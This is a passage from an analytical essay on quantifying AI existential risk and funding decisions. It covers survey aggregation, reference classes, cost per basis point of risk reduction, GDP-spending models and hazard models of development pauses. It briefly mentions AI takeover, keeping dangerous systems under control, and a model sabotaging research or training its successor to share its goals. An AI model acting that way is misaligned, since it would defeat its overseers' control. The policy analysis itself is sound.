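Cappelen and colleagues use their taxonomy to make rough estimates of this probability, which depends heavily on the four inputs. If each story has a 50 percent chance, the risk is 6.25 percent, slightly above Carlsmith's 5 percent. If each has a 10 percent chance, the risk is 66 percent. Although the model starts from destruction, it is still vulnerable to the multiple-stage fallacy, because it also calculates the risk by multiplying probabilities. A pessimist who should put each story at 10 percent, but writes 30 to avoid seeming extreme, gets a risk of 24 percent instead of 66.

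The list of stories may also be incomplete. In *Estimating the Probability of AI Existential Catastrophe*, Dung gives the example of a world where many superhuman AI systems gradually become more powerful without ever reaching a plateau. Some versions of that world do not fit well into any of the four stories. If humanity could survive there, the model overestimates the risk. Carlsmith's chain, in contrast, underestimates the risk if it omits a route to catastrophe. Building both models therefore gives a lower and an upper estimate, if the probabilities in each are sound.

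This model is easier to connect with the organizations' strategies than Carlsmith's is. MIRI and PauseAI work toward a ban, alignment researchers work on the systems' goals, and Redwood Research works on keeping dangerous systems under control. Under the formula, an extra percentage point reduces the total risk more when it goes to a story that is already likely to succeed. Raising a story's chance of success from 80 to 81 percent lowers its chance of failure from 20 to 19 percent, which cuts the total risk by 5 percent. Raising another story's chance from 10 to 11 percent cuts the total risk by only 1.1 percent. A funder who gives alignment an 80 percent chance and a ban 10 percent should therefore prefer to fund the campaign for a ban only if the same money buys at least four and a half times as many percentage points there.

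### One survey, seven answers

Even when everyone uses the same chain of premises, the method of combining their answers can change the result more than tenfold. Froolow's *'Dissolving' AI Risk* (2022) is the clearest example. It was an entry in a contest run by the Future Fund, a foundation that offered prizes for essays that changed its views on AI risk. Froolow, a health economist, surveyed 42 people from online communities that discuss the subject, 14 of whom considered themselves experts. The questions followed Carlsmith's premises, except that respondents assumed someone had invented artificial general intelligence (AGI), and a new question separated out cases in which people deliberately order an AI system to do something catastrophic.

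The respondents' average answers to the six questions multiply to 18.7 percent. Froolow then created 5,000 "synthetic" forecasts, each the product of six answers, one drawn separately at random from the respondents' answers to each question. The technique comes from a study by Sandberg, Drexler and Ord of why we see no alien civilisations even though plausible average figures predict many. About half of Froolow's synthetic forecasts put the risk below 3 percent, and about one in twenty put it at 50 percent or more. A single low answer makes the product small, and the other answers can't make up for it because none can exceed 100 percent.

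Froolow's headline figure of 1.6 percent is the geometric mean of the odds across 5,000 forecasts. A forecast with probability p has odds of p/(1 − p). The geometric mean of n forecasts' odds is the nth root of their product, which is then converted back into a probability. Very small forecasts lower this average much more than they lower the ordinary mean, which is 9.65 percent for the same forecasts.

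An employee of the FTX Foundation, commenting on *Dissolving AI Risk*, proposed a game that shows whether the ordinary mean or the geometric mean of the odds should guide a bet. A player wins if two coins both land heads. One coin is fair. The other is equally likely to be one that lands heads 2 percent of the time or 98 percent of the time. The chance of winning is either 1 or 49 percent, and over many games the player wins 25 percent of the time, which is the ordinary mean. The geometric mean of the odds gives only 9 percent. If a win pays $80 and a loss costs $20, the game is worth $5 on average, but a player who trusted the 9 percent would refuse to play.

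Another commenter found that two of Froolow's results conflict. The simulation implies a 7.6 percent chance that we live in a world where the risk is above 35 percent. Those worlds alone would contribute at least 0.076 × 0.35, or 2.7 percentage points, so the overall probability can't be 1.6 percent.

The geometric mean has performed well in large tests of ways to combine several people's forecasts of the same event, when each person has already considered everything they know. But Froolow's synthetic forecasts aren't anyone's considered views. Almost everyone in the survey thought the risk was higher than 1.6 percent.

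Mixing different people's answers also removes any correlation between one person's answers to different steps. Suppose an optimist gives each of six steps a 20 percent chance and a pessimist gives each 95 percent. Multiplying each person's answers gives 0.006 percent for the optimist and 74 percent for the pessimist, with a mean of 37 percent. If a computer instead picks between the two at random for each step, the average chance per step is 57.5 percent and the mean product falls to 3.6 percent. This matters even if both people have conditioned each answer correctly, because the pessimist's fifth answer assumes the world described by the pessimist's first four.

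Froolow admits that the method is "incredibly brittle to correlated parameters". His survey answers were less correlated than those of the imaginary pair, but keeping each respondent's answers together still raised the mean from about 10 to 17 percent. The results also depended on outliers. Removing the most extreme answers raised the headline figure from 1.6 to about 7 percent. The same 42 people therefore support at least seven estimates:

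| How the answers are combined | Risk of catastrophe, given AGI |
|---|---|
| Average of answers to a direct question about the total | 23.2% |
| Product of the average answers to the six questions | 18.7% |
| Mean of the respondents' own products | 17.3% |
| Mean of the synthetic forecasts | 9.65% |
| Geometric mean of the synthetic forecasts' odds, without outliers | about 7% |
| Geometric mean of the odds of the respondents' own products | 2.3% |
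| Geometric mean of the synthetic forecasts' odds | 1.6% |

The figures of 17 to 23 percent are the better summary of what these people believe for a decision about money, although the 42 volunteers may not be representative of anyone else. Froolow cared less about the average than about the spread. He compares the situation to buying a house in an area where a bad electrician wired some of the homes. A house with faulty wiring has a 50 percent chance of fire each year, and the others have a 1 percent chance. An owner who knows only the average might buy expensive insurance, but would do better to find out who did the wiring, and then either sell or stop worrying. Froolow likewise wants funders to spend much more on finding out whether the risk from AI is high or low, and to prepare a different strategy for each case.

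This advice is sensible if the spread reflects a fact that research could discover, but the survey can't show that it does. Two people may both answer 50 percent for different reasons. One thinks survival depends on something like a coin toss in 2040, which no study could predict. The other thinks alignment is either very easy or very hard, and research could show which. The spread also doesn't show which part of the problem money can change.

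Froolow more specifically suggests studying containment, meaning whether people could stop an AI system that already had the means to do great damage. The self-described experts gave a 76 percent chance that such a system would go on to disempower humanity, compared with 57 percent for all respondents, and this question explained almost all of the difference between the two groups' totals. In a separate exercise, the superforecasters and Carlsmith also differed most on disempowerment.

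### Starting from past cases

Carlsmith, Soares and Froolow's respondents all reason by imagining how a catastrophe would unfold. The alternative, which psychologists call the outside view, is to find a *reference class*, a set of similar past events, and start from how often they turned out badly. Zach Freitas-Groff applied this method to superhuman AI in *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover* to get prior probabilities, which are starting points that people should then adjust in light of specific arguments.

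Three of the classes give these estimates of the risk of human extinction over fifty years:

| Reference class | Range | Weighted mean | Weighted geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Species that died out after a far more intelligent one appeared | 0 to 67% | 6.7% | 0.5% |
| Past inventions that seemed threatening | 0.6 to 6.3% | 3.9% | 2.8% |
| Known threats, such as asteroids and biological weapons | 0 to 0.06% | 0.005% | 0.0004% |

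The means in the first and last rows differ by a factor of more than a thousand. Freitas-Groff's estimates of the chance that AGI causes extinction by 2070 range from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6 across all the classes and ways of combining them, with averages between 0.03 and 4 percent. The estimates for the share of humanity's present resources that AGI would control range from 5 to 60 percent, with averages between 16 and 26 percent. Existential risk should lie somewhere between the two sets of figures, because it includes permanent disempowerment as well as extinction, while AI control of resources might turn out well for people.

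Researchers who estimate risk from past data still have to make many judgements. No invention has ever caused human extinction, so the raw frequency is zero, and Freitas-Groff uses a standard statistical correction. After n threatening inventions without an extinction, the estimated chance that the next one causes extinction is 0.5/(n + 1). The estimate depends almost entirely on how many past inventions the researcher considers threatening. Counting seven gives about 6 percent, and counting fifty gives about 1 percent.

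Critics call the resulting arguments "reference-class tennis", because each side can answer one class with another. Freitas-Groff replies that some classes are more plausible than others, and that the exercise at least shows which comparison a person must rely on to reach a high or low figure. To be very worried, a person has to give a lot of weight to what humans did to other animals. Freitas-Groff concludes that the risk is too large to dismiss as far-fetched, but that most classes do not support a probability of doom above 50 percent. The first conclusion is more secure, because even a 0.03 percent prior probability of human extinction would be alarming. The second does little to rebut Soares, whose argument depends on AI being unlike anything in the other classes.

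People's initial estimates still matter after they have heard the same arguments. If two people agree that the evidence from AI research is five times as likely in a world headed for catastrophe as in a safe one, each should multiply their odds of catastrophe by five. A person who started at 4 percent moves to 17 percent, while one who started at 0.03 percent moves only to 0.15 percent.

### Comparing two published probabilities

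Two figures can differ without disagreeing if they describe different events. Extinction, AI takeover and existential catastrophe are different outcomes, but writers do not always distinguish between them. Svarc notes in *Defending Alignment* that Cappelen and colleagues seem to use "existential risk" and the destruction of humanity interchangeably.

The time horizon can matter even more. Carlsmith's estimate stops at 2070, but Cappelen and colleagues say in a reply to critics that they are considering failures over thousands of years. If Carlsmith's 5 percent came from a constant annual risk over the 49 years from 2021, and that risk continued, the total over a thousand years would be about 65 percent. A low figure and a high one can therefore describe the same annual risk, though a constant risk may be unrealistic, since the danger could pass once people learn to build safe systems.

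An estimate's conditions are easy to miss because they often appear only in the wording of the question. The Future Fund's central estimate was 15 percent, three times Carlsmith's, but it assumed that AGI would be invented. Dividing Carlsmith's 5.1 percent by his 65 percent timelines estimate gives about 8 percent on roughly the same assumption, which reduces the gap from a factor of three to about two.

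When a figure summarises many people's estimates, readers also need to know how it was averaged. Froolow's 1.6 percent and Soares's 77 percent differ by a factor of about 48. But Froolow's figure is a geometric average of answers mixed across survey respondents, all assuming AGI, while Soares's is one person's estimate that allows for AGI not arriving by 2070. Multiplying each respondent's own answers together and taking the mean of the results gives 17 percent, and Soares's estimate rises to 90 percent if powerful AI arrives by 2070. These two figures differ by a factor of about five, mostly because of disagreement about AI and how people would respond to it.

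## How much risk reduction does money buy?

Models that estimate what a foundation's ten million dollars would achieve nearly all have the same form:

value per dollar = (risk) × (share of the risk that the work removes) × (value of what is saved) ÷ (cost)

Suppose the risk of extinction is 10 percent and a $10 million grant removes one ten-thousandth of it, or 0.001 percentage points. With eight billion people alive, the grant saves 80,000 lives in expectation, at $125 each. The most cost-effective global health charities save a life for about $5,000. But if the grant removes only one millionth of the risk, each life costs $12,500, and the money would do more good in global health.

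The share of the risk that the funded work removes is the input with the least evidence. Accounts record the cost, governments have standard values for a life, and surveys at least collect people's credences about the risk, but no one has observed a grant preventing an extinction. Nuño Sempere (2026), in *Thresholds for funding existential risk interventions*, points out that a randomised trial would need several copies of the world. Modellers therefore choose the share themselves, and their choices differ enormously.

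### What a whole country should spend

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), the economist Charles Jones applies the formula to a national budget. He starts from the roughly $10 million that US agencies spend on safety rules to save one life. At that price, avoiding a 1 percent risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than a year's GDP per person (about $85,000). Spread over twenty years, that is about 6 percent of GDP a year. The calculation counts only people alive today. For comparison, Jones notes that Americans gave up nearly 4 percent of GDP during the Covid-19 pandemic in response to a mortality risk of about 0.3 percent, though he doubts that 4 percent was the ideal amount.

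The $100,000 is what it would be worth to remove the whole risk for certain. To find out how much to spend on removing part of it, Jones needs a mitigation function, which links spending to risk. If a country spends a total of z years' GDP on safety, the risk becomes

risk = δ₀ × [(1 − φ) + φ(1 − ξ)ᶻ].

Here δ₀ is the risk with no spending, φ is the share of that risk that money could remove, and ξ is the fraction of the removable part that one year's GDP would eliminate. Jones's baseline is a 1 percent risk at the end of ten years, with φ and ξ both at 50 percent. Spending one year's GDP lowers the risk from 1 percent to 0.75 percent, spending a second lowers it to 0.625 percent, and no amount of money lowers it below 0.5 percent. Jones picks middling values for φ and ξ rather than deriving them from data on safety work, and then tries others.

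The model calculates the best share of GDP to spend each year, given the tradeoff between lost consumption and the chance of a longer life. The baseline share is 15.8 percent. It falls to 8.3 percent if the risk is half as large, to 7.2 percent if spending a year's GDP eliminates only a fifth of the removable risk, and to 5.9 percent if only a fifth of the risk is removable. It rises to 29.5 percent if people also care about a future population the size of today's.

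Jones then ran ten million Monte Carlo simulations, randomly drawing φ from 0 to 100 percent, ξ from 0 to 99 percent, the value of a life from $5 million to $15 million, and the time until the danger from 5 to 20 years.

| Version | Mean share of GDP | Runs that justify at least 1% | Runs that justify nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present people only, risk of 0 to 2% | 8.1% | 65.1% | 33.1% |
| The same, plus a future population the size of today's | 18.4% | 84.2% | 15.0% |
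| Present people only, risk of 0 to 10% | 20.7% | 86.5% | 12.8% |

In the runs where the best budget is zero, either the risk is small or spending does little to reduce it. Jones's approximate test is to multiply ξ by the number of years and by the value of removing all the removable risk, measured in years of GDP. If the product is below 1, the best budget is zero. The baseline product is 0.5 × 10 × 0.6 = 3. It falls below 1 if spending is one-fifth as effective, or if the risk is 0.1 percent instead of 1 percent.

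These percentages don't fit Jones's value of life, at least in the March 2025 version. Spending 15.8 percent of GDP for ten years costs 1.58 years' GDP and lowers the risk by a third of a percentage point, from 1 percent to 0.67 percent. Jones values the life a person has left in ten years' time at about 120 years' consumption. The model treats consumption without safety spending as equal to GDP, so the reduction is worth about 0.4 years' GDP, a quarter of what it costs. The equations include ten years of spending in the calculation of how far the risk falls, but only one year in the calculation of what people give up.

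If all ten years count as a cost, the number of years no longer affects the test. The baseline result is then 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3, and the best budget is zero. Caring about a future population as large as today's would then justify spending about 5 percent of GDP instead of 29.5 percent. By a rough calculation, some spending would be justified in fewer than one in five of the main simulations and in about half of the simulations that allow risks up to 10 percent.

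A large budget is still justified at higher levels of risk. When the cost is counted in full, a ten-year risk has to be ten times as high to justify the same budget, so the best budget is 15.8 percent of GDP for a risk of 10 percent and 8.3 percent for a risk of 5 percent. Jones cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers whose median estimates of existential risk were 5 or 10 percent, depending on the question. Someone who expects a risk of that size within a decade can still accept his conclusion. At his cautious 1 percent, the case for a large budget depends on safety work being more effective than he assumes, or on giving weight to future people.

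Jones's assumption about effectiveness is very pessimistic by the standards of people who fund this work. In his baseline, spending a year of US GDP, about $29 trillion, reduces risk by 25 basis points, so each basis point costs more than a trillion dollars. Under the same function, the foundation's $10 million would buy about one hundred-thousandth of a basis point. Philanthropists think they can do tens of thousands of times better, partly because the first few projects in a small field should be much cheaper per unit of risk reduced than a programme that absorbs a tenth of the economy. Jones's smooth curve does not include these cheaper early projects.

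### What a basis point should cost

Philanthropic models usually measure cost-effectiveness in basis points of risk reduction per billion dollars, or as the cost of one basis point. Sempere wrote his review for the charity evaluator SoGive, which wanted a threshold for deciding which projects to fund, and published it a few years later. Earlier suggestions ranged from $100 million to more than $70 billion per basis point. Open Philanthropy had once used a figure of $200 trillion for saving the world, or $20 billion per basis point.

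Sempere thinks these figures apply to different decisions. A one-basis-point cut in extinction risk saves 800,000 of today's eight billion people in expectation. At Jones's $10 million a life, that is worth $8 trillion. At $5,000 a life, the cost of saving one through global health work, it is worth $4 billion. A donor choosing between global health and existential risk should compare projects with the $4 billion figure. But a donor who has already decided to work on existential risk should pay no more for that cut than the best available projects cost. Sempere once estimated that good headphones were worth at least $6,000 to him, but he had no reason to pay that much because he could buy excellent ones for less than $500.

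He proposes three thresholds. He gets the most demanding, about $5.4 million per basis point, by dividing his estimate of all the money available for reducing existential risk ($3 billion to $15 billion) by his estimate of the total risk (7 to 30 percent). If every project reduced risk at that price, the money would be enough to eliminate the risk, so funders should be eager to back any project that costs less per basis point.

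At the other extreme, he imagines a project that employs 10 million to 100 million people for decades and reduces the risk of catastrophe from 100% to zero. That would cost about $3 billion per basis point, and he would reject anything more expensive. Jones's baseline is several hundred times more expensive per basis point.

The remaining threshold is the cost of technical AI safety research, which a donor could fund instead. Sempere assumes that the AI safety community has so far reduced existential risk by between 0.01 and 2 percentage points. He also assumes that the community consists of 300 to 10,000 people, each costing $70,000 to $150,000 a year for three to seven years. Dividing the total cost by the risk reduction gives $1.8 million to $1.25 billion per basis point, with a median of $27 million. The mean is $94 billion because a few simulations combine a large community with almost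 no effect.

The assumed reduction is the weak point of this estimate. Sempere reasoned that the effect was "not completely insignificant" but surely below 5 percent, and that 2 percent seemed a reasonable upper limit. SoGive's editors thought the true effect might be larger. Sempere's calculation counts only the benefits, though he isn't sure that the community has helped at all, since it was involved in founding DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic.

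Under the most demanding threshold, a higher risk lowers the acceptable price of reducing it if the amount of money is fixed. With $9 billion available, the threshold is $4.5 million per basis point if the risk is 20 percent and $1.5 million if it is 60 percent, because the same money has to remove three times as much risk. More money raises the acceptable price. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which makes grants to reduce existential risk, expects to distribute $63.64 million from its main 2026 round. According to its *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement*, the 2025 round came to $34.92 million, well above the $10 million to $20 million it had planned. If other funders have grown as fast, a threshold based on the money available a few years ago is too strict.

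### Where the assumed effects come from

An estimate for reforming powerful institutions shows how easily the cost per basis point can be miscalculated. Its modellers assumed, based on their own judgement, that a reform programme would halve the existential risk coming from the Executive Office of the US President, and that 40 percent of the improvement would have happened anyway. Under these assumptions, total existential risk falls by 0.135 percentage points, or 13.5 basis points. A reader who took the cost to be $10 billion over a century calculated a reduction of 1.35 basis points per billion dollars. The modellers replied that they had meant a single commitment of $100 million, which gives about 135 basis points per billion, a hundred times the reader's figure. They had built the model to rank institutions and warned against relying on the absolute numbers.

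The Center for AI Safety commissioned models of field-building programmes, which bring people into AI safety research. *Cost-effectiveness of professional field-building programs for AI safety research* (2023) covers a prize competition, a social event and a workshop for machine learning professionals. *Cost-effectiveness of student programs for AI safety research* covers a fellowship, an undergraduate course, a university group and research stipends. Both measure benefits in quality-adjusted research years, which give more weight to a year of better or more relevant research. They count only benefits to technical research, so they would leave out the benefit of a programme helping someone become a good regulator.

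With these units, evaluators don't have to guess at the risk of extinction, and in principle they can check parts of the estimate by tracking what participants go on to do. The weights are still judgements. One reader who commented on the student analysis couldn't find where the published code applied an assumed tenfold difference in productivity between a scientist and a doctoral student.

A funder who wants to compare a workshop with a treaty campaign also has to convert research years into risk reduction. Suppose 2,000 people working for five years have removed 20 basis points of risk, figures within Sempere's ranges. Each basis point then took 500 research years, which would cost $10 million in a programme that produces a research year for $20,000. If the 2,000 people removed only 2 basis points, the cost per basis point rises to $100 million, and better data on the workshop wouldn't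 narrow that gap.

Rethink Priorities, a research organisation that advises donors, built a model in 2023 to compare work on existential risk with global health and animal welfare. Each simulation randomly determines whether a project works, has no effect or backfires. By default, a large project on AI misalignment had a 97.3 percent chance of having no effect. If it did have an effect, there was a 70 percent chance that the effect was good. A backfire raised the risk by 30 percent as much as success would have lowered it. On average, such a project delivers 0.027 × (0.7 − 0.3 × 0.3), or about 1.6 percent, of the benefit of certain success. Rethink Priorities offered these values as placeholders that users could replace.

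When the model included the distant future, it took billions of simulations to determine whether the average effect was positive or negative; 150,000 were too few. Nearly all the value came from rare runs in which humanity survives for a very long time and spreads quickly through space. Those runs depend on the assumption that the present is unusually dangerous and later centuries will be safer, an assumption that Thorstad, one of Carlsmith's reviewers, has criticised.

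Sempere reports another default from that model, a 0.6 percent reduction in risk for $8 billion to $20 billion, and converts it to $1.6 million to $4 million per basis point. If the 0.6 percent is in percentage points, the division gives $133 million to $333 million instead. The estimates compare as follows:

| Estimate | Assumed effect | Basis for the effect | Cost of one basis point |
|---|---|---|---|
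| Jones, baseline | A year's GDP removes a quarter of a 1% risk | Chosen by Jones, then varied | More than $1 trillion |
| Rethink Priorities, 2023 default | 0.6 points for $8–20 billion | Placeholder | $133–333 million |
| Sempere, technical research | 0.01 to 2 points by the whole field so far | Sempere's judgement | $1.8 million to $1.25 billion |
| Institutional reform | 0.135 points for $100 million | The modellers' judgement | About $7 million |

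None of the four effects was measured, but the lower three rows overlap enough to be somewhat useful. If the true cost is anywhere between $7 million and $333 million, a donor who counts only people now alive should prefer this work to global health, where saving the same number of lives would cost $4 billion. We can't tell from the table whether technical research is more cost-effective than institutional reform, because Sempere's range for research extends far above and below the reform estimate.

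### From the total to the next grant

Sempere's $27 million is an average over everything the field has done, so it may understate the price of the next basis point. If the best projects already have funding, 10 percent more money might produce only 5 percent more risk reduction. The next basis point would then cost twice the average, or about $53 million, and the foundation's $10 million would buy 0.19 of a basis point.

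A grant's effect also depends on what other funders would have done. Suppose there is a 60 percent chance that another funder would have paid for the same project, in which case the foundation's grant frees that funder's money for something else. If the money goes to a safety project half as good, the foundation's expected effect is 0.4 × 0.19 + 0.6 × 0.095, or about 0.13 basis points, at roughly $76 million per basis point. If it goes to something unrelated to AI, the cost is about $133 million per basis point, five times the original average. Sempere similarly suggests reducing an estimate in proportion to the number of people whose help is needed to achieve the result.

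Rethink Priorities' current model, which guides a fund it launched in May 2026, accounts for diminishing returns. Staff estimate how much good each of eight charitable funds does with its next dollar and how quickly that declines, using data from the funds, outside experts and their own judgement (Rethink Priorities, 2026). The model allocates an assumed $200 million in steps of $2 million. After each step, it lowers the score of any fund that has just received money, and the next $2 million goes to whichever funds are then best.

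Rethink Priorities' *How the Donor Compass model works* gives an example in which a donor who values the far future and is neutral about risk allocates $100 million in steps of $10 million. A biosecurity fund initially scores 1.12 × 10³¹ and a nuclear fund 1.11 × 10³¹. The first $10 million goes to biosecurity, which lowers its score below the nuclear fund's, so the second goes to nuclear. After ten steps, biosecurity has $60 million and nuclear $40 million. The AI fund scores 1.10 × 10³⁰, about a tenth as much, and receives nothing, though its work could still be enormously valuable in total. It would get money only if the other two funds' returns fell by about 90 percent or its own estimated effect rose.

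That estimated effect is fragile. In another example, the donor gives less and less weight to outcomes above the 97.5th percentile and none to those above the 99.9th. The AI fund's score then becomes negative and larger in magnitude, because most of the benefit was in those rare outcomes while the chance of backfiring remains. The score for GiveWell, which funds proven health programmes, falls by only about 1 percent. Rethink Priorities' *Methodology* describes the amount by which particular projects reduce extinction risk as "an uncertain assumption", and warns that small changes in how it divides the total risk among AI, biological and nuclear threats can shift large parts of the budget.

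The model is weaker on whether other donors would have funded the same work. Rethink Priorities says it lacks the data to estimate this, and relies on choosing funds that stay in touch with other donors in their field. It expects the problem to be worse in fields with more money, where several funders might want to make the same grant. Outsiders would find it hard to get the missing data for AI. The AI fund in the model, Longview Philanthropy's *Frontier AI Fund*, supported 18 organisations in its first nine months and offers its report on those grants to people considering donating more than $100,000. A foundation with $10 million could ask for the report, and could ask each applicant which other funders had seen the proposal and what they had decided.

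## When does slowing AI development lower the risk?

A funder comparing a pause campaign with a research grant first has to know whether a pause would lower the risk. That depends on where the danger comes from and what people do with the extra time.

### State hazard and step hazard

*State hazard* builds up with the time spent in a dangerous condition. If nobody can deflect asteroids, for example, a large one is more likely to hit Earth by 2030 than by 2029. *Step hazard* comes from moving into a new condition, and its total doesn't generally depend on how long the move takes. The distinction seems to come from Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014). The EA Forum's *State vs. step risk* gives AI as perhaps the clearest example of a step hazard.

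AI development could easily involve both kinds of hazard. A model in use has new chances every month to act against its developers' intentions, which is state hazard. Training a stronger model creates a system whose behaviour nobody has seen, which is step hazard. Suppose companies pass through ten levels of capability, with a state hazard of 0.01 a month and a step hazard of 0.05 for each advance. At one month per level, the cumulative hazard is 10 × 0.01 + 10 × 0.05 = 0.6, a 45 percent risk. At three months per level, it is 0.3 + 0.5 = 0.8, a 55 percent risk. Slowing down raises the risk in this example because the companies take the same steps but spend longer exposed to the state hazard.

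Unless a pause is permanent, it only delays step hazard (the risk from each step in AI development), because companies take the same steps later. A temporary pause therefore lowers the risk only if protections such as alignment methods, monitoring or regulation improve in the meantime.

### The break-even condition

To model a simple pause, let w be the monthly hazard of keeping current systems running and H the cumulative hazard of all remaining development. Let m be the monthly rate of safety progress, defined so that a pause of t months multiplies every hazard by e^(−mt).

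During a pause of d months, the hazard starts at w and falls steadily, so it adds up to w(1 − e^(−md))/m. Development then resumes exactly as it would have gone without the pause, except that its hazard is He^(−md) instead of H. The pause therefore changes the cumulative hazard by

w(1 − e^(−md))/m + He^(−md) − H = −(1 − e^(−md)) × (H − w/m).

The factor 1 − e^(−md) is positive for a pause of any length, so the pause lowers the risk only if H is greater than w/m, which is the same as

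m > w/H.

For a numerical example, take a 75 percent risk without a pause (H = 1.386), an exposure of w = 0.02 a month and a pause of 12 months:

| Safety progress per month (m) | Hazard during the pause | Hazard afterwards | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.083 | 0.152 | 0.511 | 48% |
| 0.042 (half as much) | 0.189 | 0.842 | 64% |
| 0.014 (break-even) | 0.220 | 1.166 | 75% |
| 0 | 0.240 | 1.386 | 80% |

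The 0.083 (0.0832 before rounding) is the rate of progress at which a year's pause would lower the risk from 75 to 40 percent if waiting were perfectly safe (w = 0); it was not measured. With some danger during the pause, the same rate lowers the risk only to 48 percent.

If safety progress is above the break-even rate, a longer pause always lowers the risk, but each extra month lowers it by less. The total hazard can never fall below w/m, which is 0.24 here, so even an endless pause would leave a 21 percent risk. If safety progress is below the break-even rate, each extra month raises the risk.

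The condition depends on the ratio of w to H, so a person's overall level of worry doesn't settle whether a pause lowers the risk. Dividing the estimated danger at every stage by ten leaves the break-even rate unchanged, although a pause would then reduce the risk by much less. A pause looks best to people who think current systems are fairly safe, later ones will be much more dangerous, and research on current systems will still help with the later ones.

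### The August 2026 pacing proposal

The AI Futures Project published its proposals for US regulation in August 2026, a week after the AI employees' letter. It offers four options:

- *A temporary pause.* Companies would use all their computing power ("compute") to serve customers with existing models. The group sees this as a stopgap that needs little preparation.
- *Minimum compute shares.* Companies would use at least, for example, 70 percent of their compute for customers and 25 percent for safety research. They would have to publish the safety work, because auditors would struggle to tell it apart from research that makes models more capable. A company that used this compute to improve its models would be sharing the improvements with its competitors.
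- *Older models for AI research.* Companies could automate their research only with models that finished training at least, say, nine months earlier. This would also delay the point at which a model could sabotage research or train its successor to share its own goals.
- *A cap on risk.* This is the monthly limit that the group prefers, based on outside assessors' estimates.

The group suggests starting with the easiest option and moving towards the risk cap. It would use either the minimum shares or the restriction to older models, but not both.

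Its worked example covers the takeoff period, the time between AI that fully automates software engineering and AI that outperforms top human experts at nearly everything. At full speed, this period lasts 18 months and carries a 75 percent risk of AI takeover. With the risk cap, the risk falls to about 40 percent while the United States stays ahead of China. The group says this means an average of roughly 1 percent a month for each of three companies, and admits that this is an enormous risk to allow. By comparison, US aviation rules limit the chance of a catastrophic failure to one in a billion per flight hour.

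The 1 percent figure doesn't fit a slowdown very well. A 40 percent risk is a cumulative hazard of 0.511. Three companies at 1 percent a month add 0.03 a month, so they would reach 0.511 after about 17 months, slightly less time than takeoff needs at full speed. If the cap stretched takeoff to 30 months, using the year that the group thinks China would need to catch up, each company would have to average about 0.57 percent a month to keep the risk at 40 percent. At a steady 1 percent each, the risk would reach 59 percent after 30 months. The group expects the monthly limit to be above the average because the early months should be safer than the later ones. It offers these numbers only for illustration, so they are best read as orders of magnitude.

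### Gan's model

Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, built a hazard model around the same figures. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, asks whether a regulator can promise both a limit on monthly danger and a limit on delay without knowing how productive safety research is. Three equations describe capability (F), safety knowledge (S) and the hazard rate (λ):

dF/dt = φ(F) × (xK)^0.5

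dS/dt = a × 0.086 × y(s)

λ = [h(F) + k(F) × dF/dt] × e^(−S)

Capability rises from 0 at the start of takeoff to 1 at the end. Capability research uses a share x of total compute K, and quadrupling the compute it uses doubles the speed at which capability rises. K doubles every six months, and φ(F) rises tenfold during takeoff because better models speed up research.

Safety knowledge grows with the share of compute, s, used for safety research. The multiplier y(s) is 1 at the usual share of 5 percent and rises to only 2.74 if all compute goes to safety, because half of the learning needs no dedicated compute and the rest has diminishing returns. The main unknown is the productivity of safety research, a, which is scaled to equal 1 at the value Gan fits to the AI Futures Project's example.

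In the hazard equation, h(F) is the state hazard of a model with capability F, and k(F) is the step hazard of each unit of progress. Doubling the speed of progress doubles the step hazard per month but halves the number of months, so the total step hazard stays the same. Adding 0.69 to S halves both kinds of hazard. At full speed, half of compute goes to capability research, and three quarters of the danger falls in the last three months of takeoff.

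To estimate the productivity of safety research, Gan needs a case in which extra time lowers the risk by a known amount. None exists, so he uses the AI Futures Project's estimate that risk could fall from 75 to 40 percent. That group gave 40 percent as the risk under a system of outside risk assessors. Gan instead treats it as the result of a 12-month pause at the start of takeoff, during which compute stops growing and safety research continues at its usual share. The same calculation as for the simple pause above, but with a much lower exposure of 0.00235 a month, gives m = 0.086, so each month of research removes 8.3 percent of all later hazard.

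The model therefore can't be evidence that safety research works this well. Gan says the scenario's numbers show what the group's judgments imply and are not estimates. The low exposure is also an assumption, and it makes an early pause look very good. With w = 0.00235 and H = 1.386, the break-even rate is 0.0017 a month, about one fiftieth of the fitted rate.

### Promising both safety and speed

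Gan's regulator promises to keep the total hazard at or below 0.0492 a month, or about 1.6 percent a month for each of three companies. It also promises that each level of capability will arrive at most 12 months later than it would at full speed, so takeoff can last at most 30 months.

Nobody could keep both promises if the productivity of safety research were below 0.57 of its fitted value. Without any safety knowledge, the final model's state hazard would be 2.82 a month, about 57 times the ceiling, so safety research must halve it about 5.8 times. At the fitted productivity, with all compute going to safety, each halving takes 2.9 months and the whole task takes at least 17.2 months. Less productive research takes proportionally longer, and at 17.2/30, or 0.57, of the fitted productivity it would take the full 30 months.

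This minimum is generous, because a company that used all its compute for safety would never develop the final model. Gan therefore proposes a policy that could work, called *learn-then-replay*. For the first 12 months, the company uses all its compute for safety research while its total compute quadruples. It can then follow the full-speed development path a year late, using one eighth of its compute instead of half. The remaining seven eighths go to safety research.

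Under learn-then-replay, both promises hold if productivity is at least 0.69 of the fitted value. Between 0.57 and 0.69, Gan can't say whether any policy would work. At the fitted productivity, the risk of catastrophe is 75 percent at full speed and 2 percent under learn-then-replay. With this policy, the risk rises to 8 percent if productivity is only 0.69 of the fitted value.

A hazard held at the ceiling of 0.0492 a month for 30 months would add up to a 77 percent risk, higher than at full speed. Learn-then-replay carries much less risk because its hazard stays well below the ceiling for most of the period and reaches it only at the end, and only if productivity is as low as 0.69.

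This safety requires customers to go without AI services for 30 months. Gan estimates that they lose 13 percent of the value of five years of services, but all the value of the first two years. The five-year figure is low because he assumes that customers receive services from extremely capable AI as soon as takeoff ends, and that these are worth far more than any earlier services. He doesn't weigh the lost services against the lives saved, so whether the delay is worthwhile remains open.

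A regulator with better evidence could choose a policy that sacrifices fewer services. If the regulator knew that productivity was at least the fitted value, the company could learn for 7.5 months and then give customers about 39 percent of its compute. This would reduce five-year services by 4.1 percent and leave an 8 percent risk at the fitted productivity. Research that measures how much safety work reduces the hazard would therefore be valuable even if it made no system safer.

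### Slowing down or doing more safety research?

Gan also simulates versions of the AI Futures Project's options. The table shows the resulting risk of catastrophe at three levels of safety productivity. In each column, Gan rescales the hazards to keep the full-speed risk at 75 percent.

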